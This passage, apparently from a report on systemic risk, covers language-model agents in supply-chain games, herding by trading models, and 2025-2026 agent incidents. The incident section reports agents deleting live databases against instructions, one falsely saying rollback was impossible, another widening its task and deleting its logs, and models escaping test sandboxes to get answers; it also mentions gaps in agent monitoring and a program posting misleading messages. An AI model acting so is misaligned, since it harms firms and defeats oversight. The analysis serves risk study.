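| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 |
| Student teams, median | 1,735 |
| Qwen, a small model | 728 |
| Best student team | 696 |
| Qwen with a budget and customer demand data | 652 |

Long and colleagues report that agents cut costs by up to 80%. That figure compares the best setup, in the last row, with the average of 11 student teams. An earlier article by the same researchers, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, gave 67%, because the best model at that point was Llama 4 Maverick. (The 2026 paper calls the winning model Qwen-3 4B in its text but Qwen2.5 3B in its detailed results.)

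The average makes the students look worse than most of them were, because four teams did very badly, even after the researchers left out a twelfth team with costs of 208,920. The best setup had costs 62% lower than the median team's, and the best student team came within 7% of that setup. Without any help, GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick beat the student average but not the median. The agents' clearest advantage was therefore in avoiding the very high costs that some student teams had.

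#### Variation between identical runs

Agents had bad runs of their own, however. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week version of the game 30 times for each model, with the same customer demand and instructions every time:

| | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
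| Qwen with a budget | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen after training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The worst run with Llama 4 Maverick cost more than twice the average. A fragile firm has to plan for a run that bad, because it may not have enough capital to keep operating afterward.

Long and colleagues call the growth of this inconsistency "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect is measured by comparing different firms' orders within one game. To measure agent bullwhip, the researchers took one firm's order in one week, say the distributor's in week 15, and calculated how much it varied across the 30 runs. The variation was small at the retailer and larger further up the chain. It also grew from week to week at the same firm, because a slightly different order early on changes the stock level for every later decision. Substantial variation remained even when the researchers held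 customer demand at exactly four cases a week, so only the agents' own decisions could have caused it.

A simplified model in the paper explains the growth. Random variation in a firm's target stock has a variance of σ². A random increase this week leads to an extra order now and a smaller one next week, so it adds 2σ² to the variance of the firm's orders. Each firm further up then multiplies the variance it receives by at least

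Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

where θ is the target stock in weeks of forecast demand and λ is the weight that the forecast gives to the latest order. With θ at 4 and λ at 0.2, Γ is about 3.3. If each of the four firms' targets varies randomly by about one case (σ = 1), the retailer's orders have a variance of at least 2 and the factory's at least 103. The factory's orders would then typically vary by ten cases, even if customers bought exactly the same amount every week. Like Chen and colleagues' formula, this one allows negative orders, and it assumes that the firms' random errors are independent. Four copies of one model might break that assumption by making the same mistakes.

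Long and colleagues tried to make the model's orders more consistent by asking it for 10 and then 100 answers per decision and taking the most common one. The orders varied as much as before. They concluded that this didn't help because the model had no stable ordering policy.

#### Budgets, shared data and training

A budget worked much better. Each agent had a fixed amount to spend, and the software blocked any order beyond it. In the 20-week game this cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen, which was less prone to panic ordering. In the longer game it cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and its highest cost by 45%. The limit was twice the total customer demand, which the researchers knew before the game began. A real firm would have to estimate demand, and a limit set too high gives little protection, while one set too low keeps the firm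 from responding to a real rise in demand.

Telling every agent what customers had bought that week also cut costs, by between 7% and 38% depending on the model. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' theory. But when the agents also received five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied, the more advanced models did worse than with the current figure alone.

Training brought the largest improvement. The researchers let Qwen play simulated games and rewarded decisions that led to lower costs than in comparable games. In the best version, they scored each decision by the later costs of the firm that made it, but trained one shared model on the experience of all four firms. When they instead trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training.

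That failure supports the complexity view, because four firms each improved their own agent and made the whole chain worse. Pooled training would be difficult for independent companies, which rarely share cost data with their suppliers and customers. The budget requires no such cooperation, but it only limits how much a firm can overbuy and does not steady the orders the firm receives.

### A factory fire and a typhoon warning

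Two studies from November 2026 tested newer models in disrupted supply chains. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) was a pilot with three small models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. Each game lasted 12 periods. In half of them, a fire destroyed the stock of the company at the top of the chain and stopped its production for three periods.

With all three models, orders varied far more than customer demand, with a variance 7 to 25 times as high at the retailer and 13 to 179 times as high at the top of the chain. The main reason was that models batched their orders. DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models ordered nothing in 39 to 60% of their decisions and then bought large lots, although batching saved them no money in the game. Customers were barely affected, since the retailer filled at least 94% of demand in every game.

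Amar then repeated some games with the same model and the same customer demand. In one, the factory's variance ratio was 6.9 in the original game and 113.4 in the repeat. Because identical games could differ this much and the pilot used only three demand patterns, it can't show how much the fire itself mattered. In the first round, 22 of 288 requests to DeepSeek's model also failed, and the test software wrongly treated each failure as an order for zero units. A real company could make the same mistake, and its supplier would see a customer that had stopped buying, as with the empty shelf.

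Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested four more capable models in a chain that imports goods through a port. On day 11 the agents learned that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15 an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. The port either closed for three days from day 17 or stayed open.

A closure would cut off about 12 units from the importer, so a 50% warning suggests an extra stock of six. A simple ordering rule that added half of that, at the importer only, saved a little money on average. The agents ordered more than this, and in three of the four chains even the retailer and wholesaler clearly stocked up, although the port did not supply them directly. In the table, 1.0 in the first column means as much extra stock as a chain whose importer prepares for the full expected shortage:

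| Model | Extra orders during a worsening warning | Share of goods on order that agents counted | Rise in average cost due to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 | 69–90% | 17 (3%) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 | 47–80% | 26 (4%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 | 52–84% | 62 (7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 | 27% at most | 169 (16%) |

The rise is statistically clear for the two Claude models but not for the others, in a test with only ten patterns of customer demand. Even when the port did close, the warning did not lower the average cost of any agent-run chain. Sonnet's agents lost the most, although Opus's agents ordered more in advance. During the closure, Sonnet's importer kept placing extra orders that could not arrive, while its wholesaler drained the importer's stock. Sonnet also undercounted goods already on order at least as badly as Sterman's players had. This fits Sterman's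 explanation, but four models are too few to establish it.

In normal weather, Joo and colleagues found no bullwhip effect with any of the four models, since orders varied less than customer demand at every firm. Part of the apparent conflict with Amar comes from how steady demand was. Amar's customers bought 12 units a period, give or take three, while Joo and colleagues' customers bought anything from zero to eight a day. One typical retailer in Amar's pilot ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. If demand was equally likely to be any number from 9 to 15, the variance of these orders was about 23 times that of demand. Scaled down to the average of four units a day in Joo and colleagues' study, the same pattern would have only about 1.5 times the variance of demand. The models and the information they received also differed, so neither result shows how agents in general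 behave.

### How much this says about real firms

Real supply chains show less amplification than most of these games. In 2007, Gérard Cachon, Taylor Randall and Glen Schmidt found the bullwhip effect in American industry data among wholesalers, but generally not among retailers or in most manufacturing industries. Many firms smooth out seasonal demand by building up stock in advance, which the beer game gives players no reason to do. But data on whole industries can hide swings at single firms. In 2012, Robert Bray and Haim Mendelson found the effect in about two-thirds of the 4,689 American public companies they studied, though it was usually modest.

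The games leave out much of what steadies real orders, such as long contracts, phone calls to suppliers, the option to cancel mistaken orders, and buying from more than one source. They also leave out conditions that make matters worse, such as limited factory capacity, thousands of products, and suppliers that go bankrupt. Costs in the games are only points, so they can't be used to estimate how often a chain of agents would ruin a firm. The games are better evidence about mechanisms, because people, fixed rules, and some AI agents all produced growing swings in orders without any software fault, as the complexity view predicts.

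But that view applies only if events also move too fast for anyone to intervene, and in a supply chain they usually do not. An ordering error takes days or weeks to pass from one firm to the next, which gives staff time to call a customer about a strange order. Small suppliers far up the chain are most at risk because they receive the widest swings in orders and may have little capital to absorb them. If their customers will share shop sales figures, these suppliers can compare them with orders before hiring staff or buying materials for demand that may not exist.

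## Do a firm's own limits protect it when other firms trade the same way?

A fall in share prices affects everyone who owns the shares at once, unlike an ordering error in a supply chain. Many investment funds have a loss limit, required by a lender or adopted by the fund's managers, that makes them sell after such a fall. The limit that Knight Capital lacked would instead have stopped a program from trading. A loss limit protects a fund only if somebody else will buy at close to the current price. When many funds own the same shares and follow similar rules, each fund's sales lower the price for the others and can push them past their own limits.

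### The arithmetic of deleveraging

Suppose a fund with $100 million of capital borrows $700 million and buys $800 million of shares. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, is eight. The shares then fall by 3%, and the fund loses $24 million. It now has $776 million of shares and $76 million of capital, so its leverage is about 10. To return to eight, it must sell $168 million of shares, leaving $608 million. Selling assets to reduce borrowing is called deleveraging.

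In general, a fund that keeps its leverage at λ must sell

(λ − 1) × loss

which here means $7 of shares for every $1 it loses. At a leverage of two it would sell only $1 for every $1 lost.

Now suppose that several identical funds own the same shares, and that every $1 billion of sales lowers the price by another 1%. The first fall of 3% leads to sales, which cause a further loss and more sales, until the process dies out:

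| Funds with the same portfolio | Total fall in price | Capital left in each fund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | $75 million |
| 5 | 4.0% | $70 million |
| 10 | 5.7% | $60 million |
| 20 | 11.8% | $33 million |

All the funds obey the same limit, but in the last row they lose two-thirds of their capital. A fund manager could not tell from the fund's own records which row applied, because that depends on what other funds hold. The example leaves out bargain hunters, who would normally start buying as the price fell.

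### The losses of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors, suddenly lost a great deal of money. The losses fell mainly on "quant" funds, which choose shares by computer model. According to press reports that Khandani and Lo later collected, one Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. These funds bought some shares and sold others short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, so a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on them. The S&P 500 rose on both 7 and 8 August, when the heavy losses began.

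Because outsiders could not see what the funds owned, Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same general type in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). Each day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, in equal dollar amounts. It makes money if such moves tend to reverse.

Competition had made this strategy much less profitable. Its average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007, so a manager who wanted to match the 1998 return needed to borrow far more. Khandani and Lo measured leverage as bought shares plus shorted shares, divided by capital. They calculated that the manager would have needed a ratio of almost 9 to 1 in 2007, compared with 2 to 1 in 1998, and used 8 to 1 for their main simulation:

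| August 2007 | Return at 2 to 1 | Return at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

A fund that kept its positions the same size all week would have lost 1.7%. If it had cut them each evening to eight times its remaining capital, it would have lost about 5.5%, because it would have had less invested when prices recovered on Friday. If it had sold everything on Thursday evening, it would have lost about 24%. But with unchanged positions, its leverage would have reached nearly 11 to 1 by Thursday night, and few lenders would have allowed that after three days of such losses. Khandani and Lo describe the funds' decision to cut their risk as "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous."

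They inferred that at least one large quant portfolio had been sold in a hurry, probably to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. No other market news explained losses of this size on the Tuesday. The simulated losses were worst in medium-sized companies, where such funds had most reason to trade, because shares in the smallest companies are hard to trade in bulk and those in the largest offered little profit. Prices also bounced back on Friday, which would not have happened if the strategy had stopped working. The evidence fits a sudden sale well, but it does not show who sold or whether a lender forced the first sale. Several managers might have decided separately to reduce their borrowing, without realizing how many others owned the same shares.

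In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of about 805 million trades and found signs that funds had been selling since July, with a burst on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. They also simulated a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell throughout the day. It lost money during the week of 6 August but made money before and after, which suggests that real market makers pulled back from 8 August. Khandani and Lo had assumed in their first paper that people inside the industry knew what had happened, but they now thought that even those people might have known only part of it.

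The quality of the funds' models may have mattered little. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy that buys every share with an odd identification number and sells short every share with an even one. If one large fund closes its positions quickly, all the others using the strategy lose money, even though the rule is meaningless. This strongly supports the complexity view, because the losses required neither faulty software nor a missing limit. However, managers chose how much to borrow, and that determined how much their investors lost.

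### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Twenty years earlier, pension funds and other big American investors had shown that a selling rule can cause trouble even without borrowing. They used portfolio insurance, a strategy in which investors move money from shares to cash as prices fall, using a computer model to calculate how much to keep in shares at each level of the market. A typical model required selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which Nicholas Brady led. The strategy covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares.

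In the three days to Friday 16 October 1987, American shares fell by about 10%, after poor trade figures and a proposal in Congress to end tax benefits for takeovers. Under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One client learned over the weekend that under its model it would have to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could guess that such orders were coming, and some sold first in the hope of buying back at a lower price. A predictable selling rule therefore gives other traders a reason to sell early, which makes the fall worse.

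On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold $4 billion of stock index futures, mostly through three firms, and three insurers also sold almost $2 billion of shares. Traders who profit from price gaps between the two markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock exchange. Brady's task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Each insurer's plan had relied on being able to sell quickly, but the market could absorb only a few insurers' sales, not everyone's.

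The CFTC (1988), the futures regulator, was less sure that futures selling and share selling had driven each other down. It concluded that the theory described at most a brief adjustment between the two markets that resulted from the general fall in prices rather than causing it. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* reports CFTC data that put portfolio insurance at 12 to 24% of futures sales, while the task force's figure was over 40%. Much of that gap exists because the task force left out market makers. If they are included, the $4 billion of portfolio insurance sales is about a fifth of the nearly $20 billion of futures traded, which is inside the CFTC's range.

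A bigger difficulty is that all 23 of the national markets the economist Richard Roll studied fell that month, although portfolio insurance was largely an American practice. Prices also recovered much less than in 2007. The day after the crash, the Dow regained only 102 of the 508 points it had lost, whereas in 2007 the simulated quant strategy made back most of its three-day loss on the Friday. If forced selling had been the main cause in 1987, prices would probably have recovered faster, unless the crash itself frightened investors into valuing shares less. Portfolio insurance therefore explains how fast prices fell on the Monday better than it explains why they stayed low.

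### Do language models herd?

Quant funds owned similar shares in 2007 partly because they had tested similar ideas on the same historical data. Funds that use the same few language models to read the news could also end up owning similar shares. Traders herd when they ignore their own information and copy one another, but they can also make the same trade without copying anyone if they all use the same model.

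The best evidence on copying is fairly reassuring. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a staff paper from the Federal Reserve, repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 financial professionals. Each participant received a private hint about whether an asset was worth a lot or a little, and could see earlier trades. Hansen and Lee gave the same task to four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon:

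| | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the private hint | 46–51% | 61–97% |
| Decisions based on other people's trades instead | about 20% | 0–9% |

The ranges cover different versions of the experiment. When the models ignored their hint, they usually traded against the trend. They relied on their hints even when earlier trades contained better information, which sometimes cost them money. Instructions to maximize profit made them follow others more often when doing so was profitable, though they remained reluctant. The models were also sensitive to labels, and very few of their decisions were rational when Hansen and Lee used red for a good hint and green for a bad one.

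*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) told agents in a simulated stock market how many others used each trading style. Of the four models tested, only Qwen switched significantly sooner to the majority's style (p = 0.04). With four models, the chance that at least one would produce a result that strong by luck is about 15%.

Neither experiment tests what happens when firms share a model, a question Hansen and Lee explicitly leave aside. Their participants received separate hints, while copies of one model at ten funds may all read the same announcement. Even a weak tendency to agree matters when there are many agents. Suppose 100 agents each buy or sell one share with equal probability. If they decide independently, purchases and sales typically differ by about 10 shares. If the correlation between any two agents' decisions is 0.1, the typical difference is about 33 shares,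 and at 0.5 it is about 71.

Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) found in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* that using several models may reduce this problem less than expected. They built simulated markets with 15 agents, five each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and changed only the wording of a company announcement. After a plain report of layoffs, Mistral's agents traded at 14% of their opportunities. After a version that explained and interpreted the layoffs, they traded at 75%, and their share of all orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, although they were still only a third of the agents. Over 30 markets, the orders from all the agents went from 54 more sales than purchases to 55 more purchases than sales.

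Rewording a second announcement, about raising money by issuing shares, changed which models traded but hardly affected the balance of orders, because the model families' reactions cancelled out. With the original wording, markets that contained only Mistral agents produced nothing but purchases, and markets with only Qwen agents produced nothing but sales. Mixing the models helped, as orders were that one-sided in only four of 30 mixed markets.

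Li and Bandyopadhyay then ran a preregistered test on six new announcements. Adding one favorable and one unfavorable opinion to the same facts shifted an average of 21% of trading decisions from one family to another, and 14% in a repeat with different wording. The families that gained were the same under both wordings in only three of the six cases, so a firm could not use these results to predict which model will dominate next time. The models were small and old, and the experiments did not measure effects on how accurately the market priced the shares. Li and Bandyopadhyay cite work by Ross and others, also from 2026, which found that more capable models make more similar decisions. If that holds for the models funds now use, more capable models could make the problem worse.

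No one has settled the question in real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, found no study that applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by agents. It also describes results that suggest the opposite of Hansen and Lee's. In one, models copied analysts' ratings when a prompt included them. In another, a trading program learned to post misleading messages on a simulated social network. The messages fooled an agent that traded on public mood and raised the program's profit by about 50%. Two funds with different models could still make the same mistake if both read the same ratings or false posts.

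### What a firm can do alone

The most dependable protection is to borrow less. Take the 20 identical funds again, with leverage of eight, and suppose that one of them borrows only enough to reach four:

| Leverage | Capital left in a fund with leverage of four |
|---|---|
| One fund at four, the other 19 at eight | $61 million |
| All 20 at four | $85 million |

The cautious fund ends with far more than the $33 million it would have had left at a leverage of eight, but it still loses $39 million, mostly because other funds sell. It also earns about half as much as its rivals in ordinary years, and its investors may leave before the bad week comes. Khandani and Lo argue that an agreement among funds to borrow less would not last without enforcement, because each fund would gain by borrowing more while the others held back.

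Spare cash or unused credit lets a fund wait instead of selling. Suppose the cautious fund's lender allows a ratio of eight, so it can keep all its shares. When prices are lowest, it has about $56 million of capital left and a ratio of 6.4, which is still within the limit. If the part of the fall that came from forced selling then reverses, as most of it did in August 2007, its capital recovers to $88 million. If prices stay down, as they largely did in 1987, it would have done better to sell early. Whether the fund should wait therefore depends on why prices fell, which it has to judge without seeing other funds' positions.

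A firm can also vary its models, but it should compare the orders they produce, not just count the suppliers. It could give each model the same past announcements in several wordings and measure how often they all trade in the same direction. This would show whether the firm's own models trade alike too often, but not whether they trade like the models at other funds.

### What needs an exchange or a regulator

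Only an exchange or a regulator can halt trading for everyone. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms recommended coordinated halts in 1988, and its account of Tuesday 20 October 1987 offers some evidence for them. The main futures exchange stopped trading at 12:15 p.m. This cut most portfolio insurers off from their usual market, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. After the futures market reopened, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The market recovered later that afternoon as large companies announced plans to buy back their own shares, so the halt was not the only thing that helped. A halt gives buyers time to arrive but does not reduce how much funds have to sell.

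Modern trading halts, which exchanges expanded after the flash crash of 2010, would probably have done little to protect the quant funds in August 2007. These halts take effect when one share or the whole market moves sharply. The funds lost money on hundreds of smaller moves, some up and some down, and the overall index rose on the first two days.

Anticipating that kind of danger requires knowing how much different funds borrow and how much their holdings overlap. Brady's task force wanted a single agency to coordinate rules across markets, shared records of trading, and consistent margin requirements, which set how much of their own money traders must put up. Since 2012, large American hedge fund managers have confidentially reported their borrowing and broad exposures to the SEC. The SEC can use these reports to see whether many funds are making similar bets, which no fund could find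 out alone.

Funds that share a language model are harder to supervise in this way, because they can hold different stocks today and still react identically to tomorrow's news. Hadfield and Koh point out that economists' models of spreading failures usually start from a full description of how each participant behaves, which nobody has for AI agents. A regulator could still give several large firms' agents the same invented announcements and add up the orders they would send.

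## Are AI agents a new kind of risk? Incidents of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, AI agents have deleted companies' data and run up bills. Some people see these incidents as a familiar failure of controls, in which somebody gave a program too much access and nothing blocked a harmful step. Others see a new danger in software that takes steps nobody asked for when those steps seem to help finish the task.

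One way to compare these views is to ask what an ordinary program with the same access would have done at the moment things went wrong. If it would have caused the same damage, the agent added no new risk. If it would have stopped with an error message, the agent's improvising contributed to the loss, even if an ordinary control could also have prevented it.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent 12 days building an app with an AI agent from Replit. Replit's customers create software by describing what they want. The agent could change both the app's code and its live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. The agent deleted the live database even though Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning that it should change nothing.

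Lemkin learned of the deletion too late to stop it. When he asked about a rollback, which restores an earlier copy of the data, the agent said it was impossible. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The lasting loss was therefore small, but a customer who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything, according to Fortune (2025). Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported.

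Much of the press coverage quoted the agent's own explanation. Tom's Hardware printed messages in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and destroyed months of work, although Lemkin's whole experiment lasted 12 days. A language model can produce a plausible explanation without a reliable record of why it acted. The database's logs are better evidence of what happened, and the agent's permissions made it possible.

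### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for tests. The agent had access to a token (a digital key) for PocketOS's cloud host, Railway, with permissions broad enough to reach the live system.

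The agent ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway without asking first, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). The volume held the live database and its backups. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the result the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The deletion took a single command and about nine seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene.

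The disruption lasted 30 hours. Some customers could not run their businesses without PocketOS's software, and PocketOS's staff began rebuilding what they could by hand. Leib (2026) reported for ABC, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that Crane and Railway later said the data was back. If the data had stayed lost, PocketOS might have lost many of its customers, so of the four cases, this one came closest to ruining a firm.

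Crane blamed the systems around the agent more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway let a single call delete a volume without asking for confirmation, and stored the backups on the same volume as the data. A backup stored separately, under a key the agent did not have, would have shortened the outage whatever caused the deletion.

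### The Amazon outages

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour outage in Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending. The Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Engineers had let Kiro make changes without oversight, according to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro had the same permissions as a human operator, and no second person had to approve its changes. It deleted the system to rebuild it.

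In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon did not estimate the loss, but its account suggests the loss was small. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS. It still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

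The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than they seem to. Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro made the change. The wrong permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the system, and the newspaper's account explains why it did so. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has an interest in emphasizing the permissions, but the safeguard it added suggests that it believed its own explanation.

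Managers may have contributed too. Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for AI coding tools and tracked how quickly staff adopted them, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The rule on peer review came only after the outage. Engadget also describes a far more serious AWS outage in October 2025, which disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and Amazon's own Alexa for 15 hours. Amazon blamed that one on a bug in ordinary automation software.

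In March 2026, more than 22,000 people reported problems with Amazon's shop, such as being unable to check out or see prices. Amazon attributed this to "a software code deployment". Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company then held a mandatory meeting about a series of outages, some of which involved changes that staff had made using generative AI. Such changes can include code that an engineer asked an AI for, read and approved, so these outages are weak evidence about agents acting alone. They fit better with the difficulty reviewers have in spotting faults in finished code.

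### The ledger agent's $50,000 loop

The September 2026 edition of *AI risk and resilience*, by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, describes a runaway agent at an unnamed financial company. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the case in detail. The agent's task was to find and resolve discrepancies in the accounting ledger, and it could read and change the company's billing databases.

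The agent came across a corrupted record with a missing value, and its formatting tool failed. It kept trying to correct the record, making more paid calls to outside software with each attempt. In less than an hour it made over 15,000 calls, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. Churchill does not report how the company repaired its records or which controls it added. He recommends having the software check a budget before every paid call and allowing the agent only to propose changes to the ledger.

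Each call cost about $3.33 on average. A hard spending limit of $500 would have stopped the agent after 150 calls, or within 36 seconds at its average pace, and prevented 99% of the cost. But a spending limit doesn't check whether changes to the ledger are correct, so the agent could still have damaged some transactions in those 36 seconds, and only narrower access would have prevented that.

Monitoring the bill would have been too slow. On Amazon's cloud, an action appears in the activity log within minutes but in the billing data only about a day later, according to InfoQ (2026). At the ledger agent's pace, a firm that waited a day would owe $1.2 million. An alert on the number of calls would have reached staff while the bill was still small.

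### What an ordinary program would have done

The same kind of oversight was missing in all four cases, a limit before action, but an ordinary program would have behaved differently in some of them:

| Incident | Missing limit | Likely behavior of an ordinary program |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | A block on changes to the live database | Run only the database commands in its code |
| PocketOS | A narrow key, and a delay or confirmation before deletion | Stop with an error when the credential failed |
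| AWS | Correct permissions and a second approval | Delete the system only if an engineer had written that step |
| Ledger agent | A cap on calls and spending | Crash, skip the record or retry the same step |

The ledger agent is the least novel of the four. Programs have always been able to get stuck repeating a failed step, and Knight Capital's router did so much faster, making about 1,500 trades a second compared with the agent's four or five calls a second. The main difference is that an agent can vary its attempts, so a control that blocks exact duplicates might miss the loop. A simple count of calls would catch it.

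PocketOS is the best evidence that AI agents are a new kind of risk. A conventional script would have reached the bad credential, printed an error and left the database alone. People use agents because they can look for another route when one fails, but here that ability turned a harmless fault into a deletion. The same is true of Kiro if the Financial Times is right about what it did. Replit's agent also went against a direct instruction, but an ordinary program would not have understood the instruction, so its owner would have enforced a freeze by taking away the program's access.

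AI agents change how a firm should estimate the risk. A script that needs three database commands normally runs only those three, even if its key allows 200. An agent with the same key might use any of them, including commands that have nothing to do with its task. Engineers can read a script to find out what it will do, but for an agent they also have to list everything its keys allow and any other keys it could find. Testing the agent on its usual task will not cover most of that list.

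However, firms have always employed people who improvise. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which stores other companies' code, was trying to repair a copy of a database late at night and accidentally deleted files from the live one. GitLab lost about six hours of data and discovered that several of its backup methods had not been working. Companies guard against such mistakes by limiting permissions, requiring a second person's approval and keeping separate backups, and each of these would have helped PocketOS.

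Agents differ from employees in speed and persistence. A bookkeeper who failed to correct a record three times would probably ask a colleague, and could not have made 15,000 attempts in an hour. A firm can also start hundreds of agents at once, all with the same access. Controls designed for people sometimes depend, unintentionally, on people being slow. If deleting a database used to take an engineer ten minutes and two phone calls, that delay was a safeguard, and an agent that deletes the database in nine seconds removes it. A cloud host can restore the delay by keeping deleted data for a couple of days before erasing it.

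### When a task grows, or a barrier fails

In another case, an agent widened its task rather than making one bad choice. On 10 July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to check the design of a user interface. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* that the agent went on to work on servers, login systems, auditing and the software's release. With no spending cap and no alert, it started 826 further tasks and used an estimated $78,000 of computing before anyone noticed.

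The average cost was about $94 per task, so a limit on each task might not have blocked anything. The firm needed a limit on the total, as Citigroup's London desk had needed one on the whole basket of shares. The agent also deleted most of its logs, which suggests firms should store logs where an agent cannot change them. Without logs, investigators cannot easily work out what an agent did, let alone who should pay. Cross's article is a second-hand account and the cost is an estimate, so the article deserves less weight than Crane's or Amazon's own statements.

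A cap or an access key with narrow permissions would have limited most of these losses, which supports the view that missing controls are to blame. That view is harder to defend when an agent got past a barrier that a developer had built. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several such cases from the summer of 2026. Two OpenAI models working on a cybersecurity test found a previously unknown flaw, left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get the answers. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also left its test environment to look up answers, but it used an internet connection that the testers had left open by mistake.

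Kimi's case is another example of a missing control. OpenAI's is different because the flaw was unknown, so nobody could have fixed it beforehand, and no pricing program or trading router has ever searched for such a flaw. But OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, so the models were capable of hacking and their task called for it. An agent that reorders stock has a very different task, though it may run on an equally capable model. OpenAI's case is a reason to use several independent barriers, such as a payment limit at the bank as well as one in the agent's software.

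Monitoring may not make up for a barrier that fails. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a review published in October by the evaluation group METR, found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI has since said that it patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim.

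TechTarget also quotes Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about agents that repair computer systems. Venkata warns that an agent can make a wrong decision and then make matters worse by acting on it, as Knight's engineers did. In practice, a firm has to decide how many repairs an agent may attempt before it must stop and call someone, a limit the ledger agent did not have.

### Few of these cases involve prices or purchases

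None of the four main incidents involved an agent that set prices, bought stock or traded. Most of the agents worked on software, where companies adopted them early and gave them wide access. Even *Why AI agents go rogue* (Alexis, 2026), an October article for finance chiefs, draws on incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. The lessons about keys, caps and backups should carry over to a purchasing agent, but the incidents give no direct evidence of how often one would order the wrong goods or how much that would cost.

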